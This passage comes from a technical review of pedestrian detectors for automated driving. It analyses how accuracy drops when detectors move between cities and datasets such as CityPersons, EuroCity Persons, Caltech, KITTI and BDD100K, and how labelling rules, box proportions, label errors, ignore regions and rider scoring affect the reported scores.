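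Separating the two effects takes a third detector. To test on Zagreb, for example, researchers could train one detector on all five eastern cities, one on the eastern cities except Zagreb and one on the western cities, each with the same number of pedestrians. Then:

E(West→Zagreb) − E(East→Zagreb) = [E(West→Zagreb) − E(East without Zagreb→Zagreb)] + [E(East without Zagreb→Zagreb) − E(East→Zagreb)]

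The first bracket is the effect of the region and the second is the effect of an unfamiliar city. Braun and colleagues measured only their sum. The second effect matters just as much to a company that wants to launch in a new city, because it would apply even if that city were close to the ones in the training set.

The groups also differ in ways the matching did not account for. All five eastern cities are national capitals, and none of the western ones is. The eastern group comes from five countries, while six of the seven western cities are German. Dresden counts as western although it is much closer to Prague than to Basel. The apparent effect of region might partly be an effect of city size, or of training on one country's road signs and parked cars.

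The scores suggest that the matching was incomplete. If the two groups differed only in location, the two local detectors should have done about equally well, but their LAMRs were 12.8 and 9.2. The western test images must contain more people who are hard to find, perhaps because they are further away or more often partly hidden. This does not invalidate the transfer losses, since both detectors are tested on the same images, but it means the two training sets probably also differed in their mix of easy and hard examples. Training on a different mix can also reduce a detector's accuracy.

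Still, the experiment is cleaner than most comparisons between datasets, because the equipment, the labelling rules and the number of training pedestrians were the same on both sides. When Hasan and colleagues moved a detector from CityPersons to EuroCity Persons, the transfer loss was 10.5 points, but the labelling rules and the amount of training data also changed. The losses of about 2 points between regions suggest that location accounts for only a small part of such a gap. However, the two experiments used different detectors, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure the rest.

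### Holding out whole cities

EuroCity Persons would allow a more direct test. Its training and validation annotations are available for all 31 cities, so researchers could train on 30 cities and test on the remaining one, repeating this for each city. This would take 31 training runs plus the reference runs, close to the 40 detectors that Braun and colleagues trained for the two regions alone. The scores for single cities would be noisy, especially for quiet ones such as Leipzig, but researchers would have 31 scores instead of two regional averages.

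Every official CityPersons score already comes from cities that were not in the detector's training data. The scores measure how well a detector does in a new city but not how much accuracy it loses there, because the benchmark has no detector trained in the test cities for comparison. When Hasan and colleagues moved a detector from EuroCity Persons to CityPersons, the transfer loss was −0.3. The CityPersons detector that served as the reference had not been trained in the test cities either, so it lacked the advantage that the local detectors had in the West-East experiment. This and the moved detector's larger training set may partly explain why no loss appeared.

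*Visual tracking of vulnerable road users for automated driving* (Krebs, 2026), a doctoral thesis at TU Delft, introduced a larger successor to the dataset, EuroCity Persons 2.0. It has more than 2 million images from 29 cities in 11 European countries and follows more than 220,000 people from frame to frame. It could support tests of current detectors on held-out cities, with many more images per city. However, people labelled only selected frames by hand. Software labelled the frames between them, partly using an existing detector, and errors in those labels could favour similar detectors. A test of location would be safer on the hand-labelled frames.

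The Caltech images, from Los Angeles, give a first indication of the loss outside Europe. When Hasan and colleagues tested a detector trained on CityPersons on these images, the transfer loss was 2.6 points, close to the losses between the two European regions. But the camera and image resolution changed along with the continent, and the training sets were very unequal, with 19,238 different people in CityPersons and 1,273 in Caltech by Hasan and colleagues' count. The greater variety in CityPersons probably helped the detector trained on it, so the loss looked smaller than it would have with equal data.

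The West-East figure is a poor guide to the loss between places that differ more. Stuttgart and Zagreb have similar cars, similar clothes and traffic on the same side of the road. Streets in Delhi or Lagos would have three-wheeled taxis, street stalls, people carrying loads on their heads and much denser mixed traffic. A detector trained in Europe could lose many times more than two points there, and estimating the loss would require labelled images from those streets.

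## Training on one dataset and testing on another

The West-East experiment changed little besides the location. Training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another also changes the camera, the crowding and the labelling rules, so the losses are often larger and harder to explain. But these tests need no new recordings, and they more closely resemble what happens when a company buys a finished detector and uses it with its own camera.

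### The A→B protocol

In a cross-dataset test A→B, researchers train a detector on the training images of dataset A and run it on the test or validation images of dataset B without further training. Zhang and colleagues published a grid of such tests in 2017, with three training sets and six test sets. Hasan and colleagues based their entire 2020 study on such tests, extended it in 2022, and argued that researchers should give cross-dataset tests more weight when they design detectors.

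In the same papers, the arrow can also mean pre-training on the first dataset and fine-tuning on the second. The row that Braun and colleagues labelled "ECP→CP", with a LAMR of 14.9 on CityPersons, is for a detector that also trained on CityPersons. Their cross-dataset score is 22.5, in the row labelled just "ECP".

The test dataset can influence a detector that never trains on it. Before their main experiment, Hasan and colleagues compared four backbones for Cascade R-CNN. A backbone is the part of a detector that extracts visual features from the image. They trained each version on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian and tested it on CityPersons, where the LAMR ranged from 12.8 with HRNet to 16.0 with ResNet-50. They chose HRNet and then used CityPersons as a target again in later tests. Because HRNet had already done best on CityPersons, choosing it may have slightly improved Cascade R-CNN's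 later scores there.

### Eight detectors on two datasets

In the main experiment, eight detectors were trained on either CityPersons or Caltech and tested on the other. Five were designed for pedestrians: the Faster R-CNN that Zhang and colleagues had tuned, ALFNet, CSP, PRNet and BGCNet. ALFNet builds on SSD and refines its anchors in several steps. CSP predicts each person's centre and size without using anchors. The other three were general object detectors: Cascade R-CNN, a Faster R-CNN with a modern backbone, and a copy of Zhang and colleagues' detector without the changes for pedestrians.

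The table gives the LAMR on the reasonable subset. The last two columns, the transfer losses, follow by subtraction.

| Detector (backbone) | CityPersons, home score | CityPersons→Caltech | Caltech, home score | Caltech→CityPersons | Transfer loss on Caltech | Transfer loss on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 46.9 | +12.4 | +31.5 |
| ALFNet (ResNet-50) | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 | +11.7 | +35.3 |
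| CSP (ResNet-50) | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 | +7.1 | +32.7 |
| BGCNet (HRNet) | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 | +6.1 | +32.6 |
| Plain Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.4 | +5.4 | +28.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNeXt-101) | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 | +2.1 | +24.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN (HRNet) | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 | +2.6 | +25.3 |
| PRNet (ResNet-50) | 10.8 | 10.7 | – | – | – | – |

Detectors' ranking on the dataset they were trained on is a poor guide to their ranking on another. When trained on CityPersons, BGCNet does better than Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons (8.8 vs. 11.2, lower is better) but worse on Caltech, which was filmed in Los Angeles (10.2 vs. 8.8). The ranking also reverses when both are trained on Caltech, with BGCNet better on Caltech and worse on CityPersons.

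The transfer losses on Caltech overstate how much worse BGCNet performs than Cascade R-CNN after transfer. BGCNet loses 6.1 points and Cascade R-CNN loses 2.6, but only 1.4 points of the 3.5-point gap come from BGCNet's worse score when trained on another dataset. The other 2.1 come from its better score when trained on Caltech. The Faster R-CNN with the modern backbone has the smallest loss, 2.1 points, yet it makes more errors on Caltech than BGCNet. The transfer loss is useful for deciding whether to collect and label local images, but the score after transfer is a better basis for choosing a detector to use without retraining.

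### Designs tuned to one benchmark

Hasan and colleagues gave two explanations for the losses. The first was that researchers fit pedestrian detectors too closely to the benchmarks they compete on. For example, they may choose anchors that match the heights of pedestrians in one dataset, or give every box the same proportions. General detectors rely on fewer such assumptions.

The table only partly supports this explanation, because the general detectors also had better backbones. In the comparison of the four backbones, just replacing ResNet-50 with HRNet improved LAMR by 3.2 points. Hasan and colleagues therefore rebuilt CSP with HRNet. When trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, its score improved from 12.1 to 10.1, so the backbone accounted for 2.0 points of the original 3.3-point gap between CSP and Cascade R-CNN.

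Cascade R-CNN's remaining advantage is small but fairly consistent. Hasan and colleagues published ten cross-dataset tests in which both CSP and Cascade R-CNN used HRNet, and Cascade R-CNN had the lower LAMR in nine. It led by 0.2 to 2.3 points in eight of these and by 8.0 in the other, a test on EuroCity Persons, where CSP does badly even after training on that dataset. CSP clearly won the tenth test, scoring 11.8 on CityPersons after training on CrowdHuman, against Cascade R-CNN's 15.1. The ten tests are not independent, since they reuse a few trained detectors, and each has only one published score, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

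The two detectors with the VGG-16 backbone should provide the cleanest test, because they differ only in the changes that Zhang and colleagues made for pedestrians. After training on CityPersons, the tuned version is far better on CityPersons (15.4 against 24.1, where lower is better) but worse on Caltech (21.1 against 17.6). After training on Caltech, the tuned version is better on CityPersons (46.9 against 52.4). The tuning therefore helps in one of the two directions and cannot be harmful in general, although Hasan and colleagues took the worse result on Caltech as evidence that the tuning itself does harm.

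It is doubtful whether the tuning hurt accuracy at all. The tuned version's scores of 21.1 and 46.9 match the 21.18 and 46.91 in a grid that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. The Caltech scores in that grid appear to use the dataset's original annotations, while Hasan and colleagues said they used corrected ones. The choice of annotations can change a score considerably. Zhang and colleagues' Caltech-trained detector scored 10.3 on the original annotations and 5.8 on the corrected ones. If the 21.1 does come from the original annotations, the tuned version might well beat the plain version's 17.6 if it were tested on the corrected ones.

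Cascade R-CNN's lead over CSP may have another cause. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues suggested that two-stage detectors adapt better because they line up the visual features with each proposed region before classifying it. CSP is a one-stage detector and has no such step. If this explains the lead, a pedestrian detector with two stages could share the advantage. The experiments support starting from a good general detector, but they are weaker evidence that specialised detectors lose accuracy because they are tuned to a benchmark.

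### Training data with few people and few scenes

The second explanation was that driving datasets contain too few people and too little variety. The differences here are much larger. The best detector trained on Caltech has a LAMR of 36.5 on CityPersons, while the worst one trained on CityPersons has 24.1, so no design in the table makes up for training on Caltech.

Caltech has only 0.32 persons per image, compared with 6.47 in CityPersons, by Hasan and colleagues' count, and it shows very few different people. Its images are also much smaller, at 640 by 480 pixels compared with 2048 by 1024. A detector trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons must handle both a change in image quality and much denser crowds, and the scores do not separate their effects.

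A fairer way to compare training sets is to test on other datasets. Zhang and colleagues' grid includes three older ones, INRIA, ETH and TUD-Brussels. Over these three, their Faster R-CNN has a mean LAMR of 27.7 after training on CityPersons, 37.4 after Caltech and 40.6 after KITTI, so CityPersons is clearly the best source. The number of people is not enough to explain the ranking, because KITTI has about five times as many different people as Caltech and does slightly worse. The argument about variety fits better, since Caltech and KITTI each come from a single city in a single season.

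Hasan and colleagues then trained Cascade R-CNN on two datasets outside the usual driving benchmarks. The table shows the detector's LAMR with the HRNet backbone after training on each of five datasets. Home scores are in bold.

| Training dataset | Annotated persons | Persons per image | Tested on Caltech | Tested on CityPersons | Tested on EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 13,674 | 0.32 | **6.2** | 36.5 | – |
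| CityPersons | 19,238 | 6.47 | 8.8 | **11.2** | 17.4 |
| EuroCity Persons | 201,323 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 10.9 | **6.9** |
| Wider Pedestrian | 287,131 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| CrowdHuman | 339,565 | 22.64 | 3.4 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

Detectors trained on the more varied Wider Pedestrian and CrowdHuman datasets make about half as many errors on Caltech as the detector trained on Caltech itself, although neither trained on any Caltech images. The CrowdHuman detector does much better on heavily hidden people, scoring 32.3 against the Caltech detector's 55.3, where lower is better. It does worse on small, distant pedestrians, scoring 11.2 against 7.4.

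The advantage disappears on the harder datasets. On CityPersons, both of these detectors are 4 to 5 points worse than the reference. On EuroCity Persons, the CrowdHuman detector scores 17.9, slightly worse than the CityPersons detector's 17.4, although it was trained on nearly 18 times as many people. Hasan and colleagues concluded that a large and difficult target dataset needs training images that resemble it, and they later combined both kinds of data by training in stages.

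The results also suggest that variety of scenes and resemblance to the target both matter more than crowd density. CrowdHuman has seven times as many people per image as Wider Pedestrian, but the two produce similar scores on all three targets. Wider Pedestrian has fewer people per image than CityPersons, yet it produces a far better detector for Caltech. However, Wider Pedestrian includes some driving scenes, so it has both variety and resemblance to the target.

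### From CityPersons to EuroCity Persons

The EuroCity Persons column of the table is unusual because three very different training sets all lead to scores between 16 and 18, more than twice the reference score of 6.9. Having too few people in the training images is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss. The pattern suggests that EuroCity Persons has some feature that the other datasets do not prepare a detector for.

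Cascade R-CNN's scores on different groups of people offer a clue. The table sets the 10.5-point transfer loss on the reasonable subset beside the same calculation for the other two subsets:

| Subset | Home score on CityPersons | After the move to EuroCity Persons | Reference trained on EuroCity Persons | Plain change | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 11.2 | 17.4 | 6.9 | +6.2 | +10.5 |
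| Small | 14.0 | 40.5 | 12.6 | +26.5 | +27.9 |
| Heavily hidden | 37.0 | 49.3 | 33.1 | +12.3 | +16.2 |

The moved detector fails most strikingly on small persons, where its LAMR is more than three times the reference's. This group starts at 30 pixels in EuroCity Persons and at 50 in CityPersons. Hasan and colleagues list only the CityPersons limits, but they print their EuroCity scores beside those of Braun and colleagues, which suggests that they used EuroCity's limits for those scores. If so, many of the small persons were below the 50-pixel minimum for CityPersons' reasonable subset, and developers who tune for the headline score on that subset have little reason to detect them.

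The reasonable subset of EuroCity Persons also starts at a height of 40 pixels instead of 50, so some of the 10.5-point loss may come from people between 40 and 50 pixels tall. Researchers could check this without more training by rescoring the detections from both the moved detector and the reference with a 50-pixel limit.

### Conflicting results from EuroCity Persons to CityPersons

The two main studies disagree about the opposite direction, training on EuroCity Persons and testing on CityPersons. Braun and colleagues found a clear loss in 2018. Their Faster R-CNN scored 22.5 on CityPersons after training on EuroCity Persons and 17.2 after training on CityPersons (lower is better). They concluded that dataset biases were still too strong for developers to skip fine-tuning on the target dataset. In Hasan and colleagues' main result, Cascade R-CNN showed no loss, scoring 10.9 after training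 on EuroCity Persons and 11.2 after training on CityPersons.

Hasan and colleagues also ran this test with CSP and with two other backbones for Cascade R-CNN. One was MobileNet, a light network for phones and embedded computers, and the other was Swin, a transformer. Together with Braun and colleagues' result, this gives five versions of the same test:

| Study | Detector (backbone) | Reference trained on CityPersons | Detector trained on EuroCity Persons | Transfer loss, reasonable | Transfer loss, heavily hidden |
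|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | 17.2 | 22.5 | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Cascade R-CNN (MobileNet) | 12.0 | 19.1 | +7.1 | +3.5 |
| Hasan and colleagues | CSP (HRNet) | 9.4 | 11.5 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Cascade R-CNN (Swin) | 9.2 | 10.2 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Cascade R-CNN (HRNet) | 11.2 | 10.9 | −0.3 | +3.9 |

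Four of the five detectors lose accuracy on the reasonable subset, and all five lose accuracy on heavily hidden people. The one that doesn't lose accuracy on the reasonable subset has the largest loss on heavily hidden people. Its gain of 0.3 on the reasonable subset is also too small to mean much. Hasan and colleagues report scores of 6.6 in one table and 6.9 in another for Cascade R-CNN trained and tested on EuroCity Persons, a difference of the same size on what seems to be the same test.

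The different subset limits probably contribute to the disagreement. Under the stricter CityPersons limits, which Hasan and colleagues used, Braun and colleagues' reference scores 12.2 instead of 17.2, close to Hasan and colleagues' 11.2. Braun and colleagues did not publish a score under those limits for the detector trained only on EuroCity Persons. Their 10.9 under those limits is for a detector they fine-tuned on CityPersons, so its match with Hasan and colleagues' figure is a coincidence.

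The limits cannot be the whole explanation, though. Under the same limits and with the same type of detector, changing only the backbone from HRNet to MobileNet raised the transfer loss from −0.3 to 7.1 points. The MobileNet version was 0.8 points behind the HRNet version when both were trained and tested on CityPersons, but 8.2 points behind when both were trained on EuroCity Persons instead. A developer who chose the lighter MobileNet because it was nearly as good on CityPersons would have had no warning of the larger gap.

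Braun and colleagues used VGG-16, an older backbone, so their result fits a pattern in which stronger backbones lose less. This reading is only plausible, because there was one training run for each. HRNet may also have had a slight advantage, since Hasan and colleagues had chosen it after testing on CityPersons. Overall, the evidence indicates a real loss in this direction. It ranges from about 1 to 7 points in most detectors, and a good backbone can nearly remove it for clearly visible people.

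### KITTI and BDD100K

The loss between two datasets can be much larger in one direction than in the other, and the most extreme cases involve KITTI. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the detector trained on CityPersons has a LAMR of 8.7 on KITTI, almost as good as the 8.4 of the detector trained on KITTI. The detector trained on KITTI has a LAMR of 51.2 on CityPersons, compared with 12.8 for the one trained on CityPersons. Braun and colleagues later obtained 57.7 and 17.2 for the same comparison on CityPersons.

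Braun and colleagues also tested the easier direction, in which detectors trained on other datasets are tested on KITTI. They measured average precision (AP), where higher is better. On KITTI's "moderate" group of pedestrians, the detector trained on KITTI itself reached 72.3, compared with 68.7 for EuroCity Persons and 65.2 for CityPersons. EuroCity Persons, which is larger and more varied than CityPersons, was again the better source, though neither matched training on KITTI's own images.

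Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer detector and a different second dataset in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*. They trained one YOLOv7 detector on 6,000 images from KITTI and another on 6,000 from BDD100K, with identical settings, and measured mAP for pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The KITTI detector scored 88.0% on KITTI but only 11.1% on BDD100K. The BDD100K detector scored 67.3% on BDD100K and 64.1% on KITTI.

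When each detector is tested on the other dataset, the KITTI detector's score drops by 76.9 points and the BDD100K detector's by 3.2. The second drop is small mostly because KITTI's images are easier. A detector trained on KITTI still finds far more of the pedestrians in those images than the BDD100K detector does. Transfer loss is the difference between a detector's score on the new dataset and the score of a reference detector trained on that dataset. It is 56.2 points for the KITTI detector and 23.9 for the BDD100K detector, so BDD100K training does transfer much better.

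The size of these losses depends heavily on how the researchers trained the network. Bhowmick and colleagues started from random weights so that only the chosen dataset would influence the result, whereas most developers start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. A network trained only on 6,000 frames from one city has had no chance to learn what people look like elsewhere, so a normally trained detector would probably lose far less than 56.2 points.

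BDD100K also contains night scenes and bad weather, which KITTI lacks, so some of the loss must come from darkness and rain rather than from American streets or a different camera. Testing the same detector on only the dry daytime images of BDD100K would give a first estimate of how much of the loss darkness and rain cause.

The figure for the move to KITTI is uncertain. In a second experiment, which used 8,000 BDD100K images instead of 6,000, the detector's score rose slightly on BDD100K, to 68.7%, but fell by 15.1 points on KITTI, to 49.0%. The paper does not explain this drop. The transfer loss is 23.9 or 39.0 points, depending on which result is right. Both are smaller than the loss from KITTI to BDD100K.

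The study mainly aimed to test synthetic images as extra training data. Bhowmick and colleagues used an image generator to give a 3D pedestrian model many different faces, then placed the resulting figures in computer-generated street scenes. Adding 6,000 of these synthetic images to the 6,000 real ones raised the KITTI detector's home score from 88.0% to 91.7% and the BDD100K detector's from 67.3% to 70.0%. Because these are home scores, they don't show whether the synthetic images help in new places. The training set also doubled in size, so adding other kinds of images might have helped too.

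The experiment relevant to distribution shift replaced half of the real images with synthetic ones, keeping the total constant. The detector trained on KITTI improved from 11.1% to 18.4% on BDD100K but fell from 88.0% to 45.1% on KITTI. The detector trained on BDD100K gained 1.8 points on KITTI and lost 13.8 on BDD100K. Synthetic images therefore helped a little on the unfamiliar dataset but greatly reduced accuracy on the familiar one, and 18.4% is still 49 points below the score of the detector trained on BDD100K. None of the experiments compared varied faces with a single face, so they do not show whether varying the faces had any effect. At the distances where detection is difficult, a face covers only a few pixels.

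### Class names and newer detectors

Cross-dataset scores can also fall because two datasets use different names for the same object. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, measured this effect with Faster R-CNN on four datasets, including BDD100K and Cityscapes (the source of the CityPersons images). They first scored only the classes that both datasets share. Then they used a network that compares word meanings to replace each predicted class name with the most similar name in the target dataset, and scored the same boxes again.

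According to the headings of the results table, training on BDD100K and testing on Cityscapes gave an mAP of 0.275, compared with 0.402 for the reference. Training on Cityscapes and testing on BDD100K gave 0.025, compared with 0.298. The paper's discussion contradicts the headings and describes Cityscapes as the better dataset to train on. The headings are more plausible, because BDD100K is the more varied dataset and because a later table in the paper is consistent with them for another pair of datasets.

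Renaming the classes raised these two scores by only 0.012 and 0.015. Even if these gains are entirely genuine, mismatched names explain less than a tenth of the loss in either direction. The scores are averages over all shared classes, with cars and buses counting as much as people, so they don't measure how many pedestrians a detector would miss. Mismatched names should matter even less for person detectors, because nearly every street dataset has an obvious class for people on foot.

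Both 2026 studies confirm that large, unequal losses still occur, but they tested older detectors. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, and YOLOv7 is several versions behind YOLO26. The MobileNet and HRNet results show how much the loss can change with the backbone alone, so the figures may not hold for newer detectors, which would need to be tested separately.

Open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects a text prompt names, do not fit the A→B protocol well. Developers usually train them on huge mixtures of images and text, so there is no single dataset A, and the mixture may include images from B. Researchers could avoid this overlap by recording the test images after the detector's release. They would also need to fine-tune a copy of the detector on images from the same streets as a reference, because a good score from the original could just mean that the streets were easy. Chakraborty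 and colleagues did not test an open-vocabulary detector, although they call their renaming method "open-label".

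## Labelling rules that change the score

Mismatched class names explain little of the loss between datasets, but other labelling rules can matter more. Datasets differ in how wide the box around a person should be, which people the scoring leaves out, and whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian. A detector learns its training dataset's rules along with what people look like. When it is tested under different rules, its score can drop even if it finds everyone, and the transfer loss includes this drop.

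### Fixed and tight boxes

Every full-body box in CityPersons has a width 0.41 times its height. Zhang and colleagues fixed this ratio because a person's width keeps changing as they walk, and because detectors learn better from examples in which the body sits at the same place in the box. *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) gives 0.41 as the average width-to-height ratio of pedestrians.

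Braun and colleagues chose tight boxes for EuroCity Persons, partly because pedestrians' proportions vary widely and partly to stay comparable with KITTI. The median width-to-height ratio of EuroCity boxes is 0.34. *Exploring Multi-Branch and High-Level Semantic Networks for Improving Pedestrian Detection* (2018) reports an average ratio of 0.36 for KITTI.

Suppose a detector trained on CityPersons finds a person who is 100 pixels tall and draws a box 41 pixels wide. If the annotator's tight box has the same height and lies inside the detector's box, the IoU is just the tight width divided by 41:

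| Width of the tight box | IoU with the 41-pixel box | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 34 px (EuroCity median) | 0.83 | Hit |
| 25 px | 0.61 | Hit |
| 20 px | 0.49 | Miss and false positive |

The detector found the person in all three cases. A tight box of 20 pixels might belong to someone standing side-on with their legs together. The difference in box shape is harmless on its own for the median pedestrian.

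A detector trained on looser boxes has less room for other errors. If it also makes its box 15% too wide and 15% too tall, the IoU with the 25-pixel box falls from 0.61 to 0.46, and the hit becomes a miss. A detector trained on tight boxes could make the same error and still reach 0.76.

The two kinds of box can also have different centres. If a man's body extends 12 pixels to the left of his centre line and his outstretched arm reaches 50 pixels to the right, his tight box is 62 pixels wide, while the fixed box extends 20.5 pixels to either side of the line. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.46, but it would be 0.66 if they had the same centre.

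### CSP on EuroCity Persons

One detector's scores suggest that box shape could have a large effect. CSP, the anchor-free pedestrian detector, has a LAMR of 19.4 when trained and tested on EuroCity Persons and 19.6 when moved there from CityPersons. Its transfer loss is only 0.2 points, but that is because the reference is so poor. Hasan and colleagues tested it alongside Cascade R-CNN, with the same backbone:

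| Detector | Training dataset | EuroCity Persons, reasonable | EuroCity Persons, small | CityPersons, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | EuroCity Persons | 19.4 | 50.4 | 11.5 |
| CSP | CityPersons | 19.6 | 51.0 | 9.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | EuroCity Persons | 6.9 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | CityPersons | 17.4 | 40.5 | 11.2 |

CSP evidently learned to recognise people when trained on EuroCity images, since that version scores 11.5 on CityPersons. The same version does badly only when the test images also come from EuroCity.

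The design of CSP may explain this. In *Center and Scale Prediction*, Liu, Hasan and Liao (2019) had the network predict only a person's centre and height, then set the width to 0.41 times the height. On Caltech, which has fixed proportions too, a version that predicted the width separately had a LAMR of 4.73, compared with 4.62 for height alone. This is unsurprising, because software had calculated the annotated widths from the heights. For faces, whose proportions vary more, Liu and colleagues considered both predictions necessary.

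If Hasan and colleagues kept the height-only version of CSP, it could not learn EuroCity's tight boxes however long it trained. Even a small share of unmatched boxes could then raise LAMR considerably. Suppose each image has four countable pedestrians and CSP cannot match the tight boxes of 5% of them. If CSP is confident about these people, its predicted boxes for them add 0.2 false positives per image, which exceeds six of the nine FPPI values used in LAMR. To reach those six values, the software has to raise the confidence threshold, which also discards many correct detections.

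Box shape is probably only part of the explanation. A difference in proportions gives the same IoU at any size, so it should affect tall and short people about equally. But with EuroCity training, CSP's LAMR is 2.8 times Cascade R-CNN's on the reasonable subset and 4 times on small persons. CSP may also miss very small figures, which CityPersons leaves out of its reasonable subset.

Hasan and colleagues named constrained proportions among the adaptations that usually make pedestrian detectors generalise worse. Their later explanation is that CSP lacks a feature-alignment step, but that does not explain why training on EuroCity barely helps, or why CSP beats Cascade R-CNN when both are trained and tested on CityPersons.

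The claim that the fixed proportions caused much of CSP's poor score is therefore only an inference. Retraining CSP on EuroCity with the separate width prediction would test it directly. An easier test would be to set the width of each EuroCity test box to 0.41 times its height and rescore the existing detections.

Fixed proportions cannot explain all the accuracy that detectors trained on other datasets lose on EuroCity Persons. Cascade R-CNN also does badly there after training on CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian, neither of which has fixed proportions, according to Hasan and colleagues.

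### Errors in the training labels

Braun and colleagues measured how much a detector depends on its training labels by damaging them on purpose. They retrained Faster R-CNN on each damaged version of the EuroCity labels and compared its LAMR on the reasonable subset with a baseline of 9.4:

| Change to the training labels | LAMR | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | – |
| Delete 10% of boxes | 10.2 | 0.8 |
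| Delete 25% of boxes | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Shift 10% of boxes | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| Shift 20% of boxes | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Shift 50% of boxes | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Add 20% false boxes at random places | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Add 50% false boxes at random places | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Add 10% person-like false boxes | 12.7 | 3.3 |

There is only one score for each setting, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

Deleting boxes leaves the network with fewer people to learn from, and the network may also use the unlabelled people as examples of background. Deleting a quarter of the boxes adds 2.3 points, while training on three quarters of the data with intact labels adds only 0.6 points. The other 1.7 points probably come from people being used as background.

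Tests of R-FCN with and without hard example mining support this explanation. Hard example mining concentrates training on the examples the network gets most wrong. If the network gives an unlabelled person a high score, the method counts that as a serious error and keeps selecting the example. Deleting 25% of the boxes raised R-FCN's LAMR by 3.0 points with hard example mining and by 1.7 without it.

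For the shifted labels, Braun and colleagues moved boxes four pixels up or down and four pixels left or right. A network trained on these labels learns less exact positions, so the boxes it predicts are more likely to fall below the IoU threshold. Accuracy drops most for people who appear small in the image. At EuroCity's median proportions, the IoU between the original box and the shifted one is 0.86 for a person 200 pixels tall but 0.47 for one 40 pixels tall. Shifting a fifth of the boxes lowers accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the directions are random and most boxes are still correct.

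Random shifts are a poor guide to how much a different labelling rule lowers the score. Every CityPersons box has the same proportions, so a network trained on the dataset learns them reliably. The rule doesn't lower the network's score on CityPersons, but it has its full effect on a dataset with tight boxes.

False boxes at random places are mostly harmless because they share no appearance that the network could learn, but false boxes around person-like objects do. Braun and colleagues ran a partly trained SSD detector on the training images and labelled its 11,000 most confident false positives as pedestrians. Faster R-CNN learned from these labels to respond to the objects that detectors already confuse with people. Adding 10% of these false labels did more harm than deleting 25% of the real boxes.

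All these figures come from 2018 experiments with Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. Transformer detectors choose their training examples differently, by pairing each annotated person with one query, so the same errors could reduce their accuracy by more or less.

### Ignore regions

Annotators mark an ignore region where they cannot label individual people reliably. In EuroCity Persons, they do this for people under 20 pixels tall, doubtful cases and groups whose members they cannot tell apart. The scoring software also ignores people behind glass and people who are sitting or lying down.

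An ignore region can be far larger than a person, so IoU is unsuitable for deciding whether a detection belongs to it. A 40 by 100 pixel box inside a 400 by 150 pixel group region has an IoU of only 0.07 with the region. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) instead divides the shared area by the detection's area, which gives 1 in this example. It does not count an unmatched detection as a false positive if the result is at least 0.5.

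Datasets also differ in what they ignore. For CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues had annotators search each image for posters, statues, mannequins and reflections of people, and mark them as ignore regions. EuroCity's annotators labelled depictions and reflections as a separate class, and Braun and colleagues counted detections on them as false positives. Mistaking a poster for a pedestrian therefore raises a detector's FPPI on EuroCity but not on CityPersons.

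These rules can also be misapplied within a single dataset. Feifel and colleagues found that some boxes for clearly visible people in CityPersons were wrongly marked as ignored, and moved them to a different group.

Ignore regions also affect training. Without special handling, the training software takes background examples from these regions, although they often contain real people, as also happens with deleted boxes. When Braun and colleagues dropped the handling, LAMR rose from 9.4 to 10.9 on the reasonable subset and from 22.8 to 24.5 on small persons. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size on Caltech, where adding the handling lowered LAMR by 1.3 points.

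### Riders

A person on a bicycle has a head and upper body much like a pedestrian's, so pedestrian detectors often respond to both. By default, the scoring for EuroCity Persons and CityPersons neither rewards nor penalises a pedestrian detection on a rider. When Braun and colleagues counted these detections as errors, the LAMR of the same baseline detector on the same images rose by 17%, from 9.4 to 11.0.

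The baseline was trained only on the pedestrian class. Adding riders as a second training class lowered the LAMR to 10.3 under the strict rule but changed it by only 0.1 under the lenient one, so the detector became better at telling riders from pedestrians but hardly any better at finding pedestrians. Including the bicycle in the rider's box made little difference, giving a strict score of 10.5.

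The strict rule suits a system that has to predict where people will go, because cyclists move differently from pedestrians. But it penalises detections that are useful to a system that only has to avoid hitting anyone.

### Separating label effects from visual ones

Rescoring the same detections with a looser IoU threshold, such as 0.3, quickly indicates how much box placement affects the score. The person with the 20-pixel tight box, the one whose detected box was 15% too large and the man with the outstretched arm would then all count as hits. If the moved detector's LAMR falls much more than the target-trained reference's, many of its apparent misses are people it detected but boxed differently.

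*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) makes a similar distinction when comparing KITTI's original labels with a corrected set. A person in the corrected set counts as missing from the original labels if no original box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.1, and as misaligned if the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. Researchers could sort the misses of a detector moved to a new traffic scene into the same two groups.

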